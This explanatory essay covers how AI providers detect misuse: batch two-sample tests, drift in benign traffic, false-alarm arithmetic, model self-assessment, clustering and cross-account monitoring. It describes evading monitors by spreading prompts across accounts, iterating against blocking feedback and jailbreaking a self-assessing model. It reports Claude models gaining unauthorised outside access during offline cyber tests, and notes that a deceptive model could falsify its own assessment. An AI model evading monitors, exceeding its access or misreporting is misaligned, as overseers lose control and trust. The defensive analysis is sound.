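Some attacks leave no harmful text in any single conversation. Someone might ask about a reagent on Monday, glassware on Tuesday and reaction temperatures a week later. A detector that scores one conversation at a time can't find this pattern, however good its representation is, because the pattern appears only across several conversations.

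*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) addresses this problem for iterative jailbreaks, in which an attacker sends many versions of a request and learns from each response. It proposes using a two-sample test to check whether a whole batch of prompts comes from the same distribution as benign traffic. The paper also notes that benign traffic heavily dilutes the attacker's requests, which is a serious difficulty for this approach.

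Diluting an attacker's prompts with ordinary ones can hide an attack that would be easy to detect alone. Suppose 2% of ordinary prompts concern laboratory chemistry, and an attacker sends 1,000 prompts of which 6% do. In 1,000 ordinary prompts, the expected number about chemistry is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The attacker's 60 are about nine standard deviations above that, so a test on this account alone would easily find the difference. If the same 1,000 prompts are mixed with 99,000 ordinary ones, the batch contains about 2,040 chemistry prompts where 2,000 would be normal, and the standard deviation is about 44. The excess of 40 is then less than one standard deviation, which is too small to notice.

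The choice of batch therefore matters as much as the test. Grouping prompts by account stops working if the attacker spreads them across 50 accounts. It also fails to separate attackers from unusual legitimate users, as it was meant to, because a chemistry teacher's account would be just as far from the average as the attacker's. A two-sample test can show that a group of prompts differs from normal use, but someone still has to find out why.

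### Ten years of changing traffic

The teacher is one unusual user of a service whose overall use hasn't changed. Benign shift, a change in legitimate use as a whole, can cause many more false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 5% of normal inputs, and a new, harmless activity grows to 10% of legitimate use. If the detector flags every instance of that activity, its false-positive rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

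The best long-term measurements come from network traffic. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) used records collected from November 2006 to December 2015 by 348 honeypots at Kyoto University. A honeypot is a computer that poses as an ordinary machine to attract attackers. The researchers trained 11 detectors, none of which learned from labelled attacks, on data from 2006 to 2010. They then tested them on other records from those years and on two later periods. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the detectors. Deep SVDD, local outlier factor, the isolation forest and the one-class support vector machine have appeared in earlier experiments. COPOD scores how extreme an input's values are, and the BERT detector is a small language model that predicts hidden parts of each record.

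| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
| Isolation forest | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| COPOD | 0.856 | 0.542 | 0.504 |
| BERT | 0.845 | 0.861 | 0.282 |
| Autoencoder | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.769 | 0.714 | 0.496 |

By 2014, the best of the 11 detectors did no better than chance. The autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.200, meaning it rated a random attack as less suspicious than a random normal connection about 80% of the time. It had already fallen below chance in the middle period.

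Benign-only detectors show zero degradation in held-out attack tests only when normal use stays the same. Here the autoencoder lost 0.61, far more than the supervised classifiers lost on average in the network comparison by Rasyidi and colleagues. Training only on normal use therefore doesn't protect a detector when normal use changes. The two figures come from different data, so they don't show which kind of detector is more fragile overall.

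Dragoi and colleagues found that normal traffic in the Kyoto data from 2014 and 2015 differed greatly from that of the training years, while attacks from those two years resembled the training years' normal traffic. One likely cause is a jump in requests to DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, from 4% of traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014. A detector that had learned normal traffic from 2010 would therefore tend to flag harmless connections and miss the attacks.

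The data come from honeypots, which start no connections themselves, so nearly everything that reaches them is unsolicited, and 89.5% of the records count as attacks. The remaining tenth, which the dataset labels normal, may change in different ways from office traffic or chatbot use. The main comparison also includes no supervised classifier. One trained on the attacks of 2006 to 2010 might have failed too, since later attacks looked like earlier normal traffic.

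Better training on the old data helped only a little. Dragoi and colleagues trained the BERT detector one year at a time, with each new version learning partly to imitate the last. Its AUROC was about 3% higher on average than when it was trained on all the years at once. Retraining on current traffic would presumably help much more, but someone would have to make sure that traffic contained no unnoticed attacks.

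### Whether supervised monitors have the same problem

Defenders of benign-only detection reply that every monitor depends on its training data. Ganguly and colleagues argue that supervised guardrails also fail badly when the subject changes, and that models trained on human preferences refuse too much in situations those preferences didn't cover. Their own detector needs a carefully chosen set of safe examples, but they think all safety methods share this requirement.

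Earlier results show that training on labelled harm doesn't make a monitor immune to changes in benign use. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the supervised probe raised far more false alarms on a new benign collection. Two models trained on labelled harm also flagged more of the unusual harmless prompts than SelfGuard did.

The two kinds of detector still fail for different reasons. A benign-only detector is meant to flag unfamiliar activity, whereas a supervised classifier may let it pass. In the two-number example, the autoencoder flagged the new attack (1, 3) and the supervised classifier missed it. If (1, 3) instead comes from a legitimate user with a new task, the autoencoder has raised a false alarm and the classifier is right. The two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which case it is. Wilkie and colleagues argue that anomaly detectors for networks can't distinguish new kinds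 of benign traffic from attacks, and that the resulting false alarms make the detectors unsuitable for practical use.

Operators can correct benign-only detectors more quickly than supervised classifiers. If a new kind of legitimate use causes false alarms, the operator can add examples of it to the normal data without collecting any attacks. Ganguly and colleagues report that their detector already performs well with 500 safe examples, so the additions might not have to be large. But the operator first has to notice the new use and check it, and until then it continues to cause false alarms for the people doing it.

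### What false alarms cost when attacks are rare

Misuse is a tiny share of what most people do with a chatbot, so even a small false-positive rate can swamp the real alarms. Let π be the share of conversations that are malicious, r the monitor's recall and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are malicious, and a monitor catches 95 of them. The table shows the results for two false-positive rates, taken purely for illustration from the network test by Wilkie and colleagues. Each rate is an average over the two attacks withheld from training. The autoencoder trained only on benign traffic, while CLAD also used labelled attacks.

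| Detector | False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 18.5% | about 184,600 | 95 | 0.05% |
| CLAD | 0.53% | about 5,300 | 95 | 1.8% |

At the autoencoder's rate, a reviewer would have to read almost 2,000 flagged conversations to find a malicious one. At two minutes each, reading all the flagged conversations would take more than 6,000 hours. CLAD's rate would reduce that to about 180 hours, which a team could manage, but 98 of every 100 flagged users would still have done nothing wrong. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or roughly one harmless conversation in 10,500.

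This comparison doesn't show that supervised training is better in itself. The ordinary supervised network in the same test had an average rate of 50%, almost entirely because it failed on Heartbleed, and would have raised about half a million false alarms. The rates also come from only 23 examples of two network attacks, so a language-model monitor's rates could be very different.

If anything, the averages understate the false-positive rates both detectors would have in use. Wilkie and colleagues measured the rate separately for each attack, at whatever threshold caught 95% of it. An operator who wanted one threshold to catch at least 95% of both attacks would have to use the lower of the two, and the autoencoder would then flag about 34.7% of benign traffic and CLAD about 0.73%. The operator also couldn't find that threshold beforehand, because doing so requires examples of the new attacks.

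Benchmarks tend to understate the problem of false alarms because they contain so many attacks. In the Kyoto records, where 89.5% of connections count as attacks, about 98% of alarms from a detector with the same 95% recall and 18.5% false-positive rate would be correct, compared with 0.05% on the imagined chatbot service.

One remedy is to follow each alarm with a closer look. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using their detector to screen for unusual prompts and a method that can reason about intent to handle cases near the boundary. Suppose a second monitor examines every flagged conversation, again catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. With CLAD as the first stage, about 90 real alarms and 53 false ones would remain, for a precision of 63%. With the autoencoder, about 1,850 false alarms would remain and precision would be just under 5%.

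These figures assume that the two monitors make mistakes independently. That is optimistic, since a harmless conversation strange enough to set off one monitor may well set off the other. The second monitor also can't catch an attack that the first one missed because it looked ordinary, since it never receives that conversation.

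## How deployed monitors find misuse that nobody has labelled

Anthropic and OpenAI have described how they look for misuse that their existing classifiers miss. They ask the model to judge its own conversations, sort conversations by topic, and search for patterns across many requests. None of these methods scores inputs by reconstruction error, though either company could use an autoencoder without saying so. Anthropic's comparison of suspicious activity on an account with typical usage comes closest to benign-only detection. Google's activation probes for Gemini and Sangfor's guardrail both rely on labels.

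### A model that reviews its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then briefly assesses whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), users never see this exchange and it does not enter the later conversation.

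A separate monitor would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning. Claude has just processed it, and the KV cache stores its calculations for every earlier token, so the only extra work is processing the new instruction and generating a few tokens of output. 凤凰网 reports that this adds less than 2% to the computation, compared with almost a quarter for some dedicated monitors.

Claude learns to write these assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which applies Anthropic's detailed safety rules to example conversations. The first stage trains Claude only on the assessment at the end of each example, so Claude doesn't learn to imitate the harmful conversation before it. A second stage then rewards Claude for using the right format, for flagging and classifying the harm correctly, and for giving a priority score close to the stronger model's. Self-assessment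 is therefore a supervised classifier by the definitions used here. It can find misuse that nobody has labelled because a large language model has learned a great deal about harm before this training starts.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another model, which may be wrong. If the stronger classifier caught 90% of real misuse and never flagged anything harmless, self-assessment would catch at least 0.78 × 90%, or about 70%, of real misuse. It would catch about 80% if it also found everything the classifier missed, but the comparison would count those extra catches as false positives.

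A held-out test gives better evidence about unfamiliar misuse. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell. For fraud, it stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. Removing a whole kind of harm makes for a harder test than withholding one style of jailbreak. The result is also much better than Sangfor's guardrail achieved on threats missing from its training.

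But fraud was missing only from the example assessments. Claude's earlier training had certainly included it, so the test doesn't show how Claude would judge a harm that nobody has thought of. Model size also mattered. In a comparison of four models, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

### What self-assessment found and what it could miss

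Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September 2026, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude to write scripts for "pig-butchering" scams, in which criminals befriend people online and persuade them to make fake investments.

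Both cases involve familiar harms that other monitors had missed, so they are evidence of better coverage more than of an ability to recognise new harms. Self-assessment also flagged attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train a rival model, and cases where Claude had acted without the user's permission. These are less like the usual kinds of misuse, although Anthropic already knew that both could happen.

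If Mythos Preview, the teacher, fails to recognise something as harmful, Claude has no labelled example to learn from, so the method has the same gap. Self-assessment is also a poor safeguard against misbehaviour by the model itself, because a model that deliberately deceived its users could also give a false assessment.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, also objects that if an attacker has jailbroken Claude, the same model then has to recognise that it was tricked. A separate monitor may understand the conversation less well, but the attacker hasn't already persuaded it to cooperate. The misuse found since June shows that a model can cooperate with a user, or at least fail to stop one, and still report the conversation afterwards. It doesn't show how often an attacker has fooled Claude during both the conversation and the assessment, because such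 a case would produce no flag. O'Shei recommends keeping independent controls alongside self-assessment, and Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several.

### Flagging for review instead of blocking

Self-assessment is much less effective at blocking attacks in real time. 凤凰网 reports that it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% when used this way. A blocked attacker learns that something in the request triggered the monitor, and can keep changing the request until it passes. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background, where attackers get no such feedback.

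Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods and targets resembled those of Russian state espionage. The group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, modify and rebuild it until none did. These were antivirus products, not a language-model monitor, but the group could automate the process only because it could see whether each version was detected.

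An operator can also accept more false alarms from a monitor that runs in the background. A false alarm from a blocking monitor immediately denies a legitimate user an answer. If the monitor only flags conversations for review, a false alarm uses computation or a reviewer's time, and the user loses some privacy if a person reads the conversation, but they can carry on working. This monitor only has to narrow the search, so it doesn't need to distinguish harmful activity from other unusual activity, which a benign-only detector can't do reliably.

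Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of this kind, although it concerned the company's own tests, not customers. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, so Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude then reviewed these and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

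The first scan reduced the reading by 98% because it flagged only 1.9% of all traffic, though blocking that much traffic to catch four incidents would be absurd. The scan looked for a known warning sign. A benign-only detector would look for anything unusual instead, but the arithmetic would be the same. It would also share the scan's main weakness, which is that Claude never reviewed the transcripts the first stage left out.

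Grouping the flags can reduce the number of false alarms much further. Each night, Anthropic's system gathers the flags from self-assessment by organisation, and accounts with several serious flags in one day go to the safety team. Suppose a service has 20,000 customers with 50 conversations each per day, and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. Blocking on every flag would interrupt about 10,000 harmless conversations a day. If the operator instead reviews only customers with at least five flags, the chance that a harmless customer reaches that number is

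P(at least 5 false alarms in 50) ≈ 0.00015,

so about three harmless customers a day need a review. A customer with ten malicious conversations would still reach five flags about 99% of the time if the monitor caught each one with a probability of 78%.

These figures assume that false alarms are independent, and for some customers they won't be. A security company that tests its clients' networks could set off the monitor all day. To handle this, Anthropic lets an administrator add a note to the assessment instruction, for example that a customer has permission to look for flaws in a particular piece of software. Claude then accepts work on that software but still flags attacks on anything else. An autoencoder would need examples of the new activity before it stopped raising alarms, whereas a language model can follow a description of it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse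 of AI* lists monitoring and access control as the two safeguards that developers apply at deployment, and such a note combines them.

Reviewing conversations later can't replace blocking when a single answer could do great damage. A safety team that reviews conversations afterwards can stop a scam that runs for months, but it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen. Anthropic therefore gave the blocking classifiers on Fable 5 a wider safety margin than those on earlier models, so they also block harmless requests more often. When a biology classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic expected this to frustrate many legitimate biologists, but accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

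### Sorting conversations into clusters

Unlike self-assessment, clustering does not have to start with an idea of what counts as harm. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool in which a language model summarises each conversation and an algorithm groups summaries with similar embeddings. A model then describes each group, so analysts can see what people are using Claude for without reading individual conversations. By August 2025, Anthropic's monitoring for harmful use included an "insights tool" of this kind, which groups conversations into broad topics.

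Suppose that in 4,000 conversations in one week, users ask for a friendly message from a woman who has just moved to a new city and likes to talk about investing. Any one request could be for a novel or a dating profile, but the cluster looks much more like a scam, and an analyst can spot it without having seen that scam before.

A benign-only detector could easily miss the same campaign, because the requests are ordinary and may be common in its training data, as the repeated anomalies were in Han and colleagues' tests. Clustering finds repeated requests and anomaly detection finds rare ones, so the two methods tend to catch different attacks. For example, a new jailbreak tried only once will not form a cluster, but an anomaly detector may flag it as unusual.

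Clustering alone isn't enough to decide what to block. Requests for wedding speeches would also form a large, dense cluster, and clustering doesn't distinguish them from the scam. A person or a language model has to read the descriptions and decide which clusters to investigate.

### Patterns across requests and accounts

Anthropic's threat report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 includes misuse that a single conversation might not reveal. In one case, a French-speaking criminal used ten cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and other secrets. Security researchers also search apps for exposed passwords, so a request for help with the code needn't look suspicious. The criminal then stole and sold data, which made the purpose clear.

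Even a person's identity may not settle the question. Another attacker in the report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. Some of this person's work was presumably indistinguishable from an honest researcher's.

Stolen credentials are a more promising target for benign-only detection. In the same group of cases, an attacker used a company's stolen API key, the code that lets its software use an AI model, for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor with a record of an accounting firm's normal activity, for example, could flag the firm's account when it starts probing computer networks, even without any information about the attacks. Denning proposed this kind of profile for computer users in 1987. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards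 with our customers* says that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, but it doesn't specify which algorithm does this.

An operator can compare activity over time only if it keeps records, so Anthropic began retaining data for 30 days with Fable 5. Many banks, hospitals and other regulated customers found this difficult to accept. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026, lets these customers keep the data in their own cloud storage. Automated systems check a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. The flags go to the customer, whose own staff separate real misuse from false alarms.

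This arrangement suits attacks on the customer, such as those by a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen key. It seems less suited to cases where the customer is the attacker, since the customer's staff would review the flags.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's earlier monitors for customers who don't allow data retention judged each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions, such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, or threats disguised as routine research. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against an account, so a malicious customer can't simply ignore the warning. But OpenAI has to judge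 whether an alert is a false alarm without seeing the conversation, unless the customer shares it.

OpenAI has also said, in a report quoted by Gizmodo, that it focuses on patterns in attackers' behaviour rather than isolated interactions. Neither company has published false-positive rates for these cross-account systems, so they can't be compared with the detectors in the research literature.

Such systems can currently use only as many nominations as people can investigate. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for a system that investigates attacks across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Automating investigations would make a less precise first stage practical, including a benign-only one. But it would also remove some of the human checks that make false alarms tolerable, particularly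 if the system could suspend accounts by itself.

Once investigators confirm a new kind of misuse, they have labelled examples that can be used to train a supervised classifier. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers and extended its activation probes to cover the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous users. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found those accounts, so the new training data can include only attackers they had already detected.
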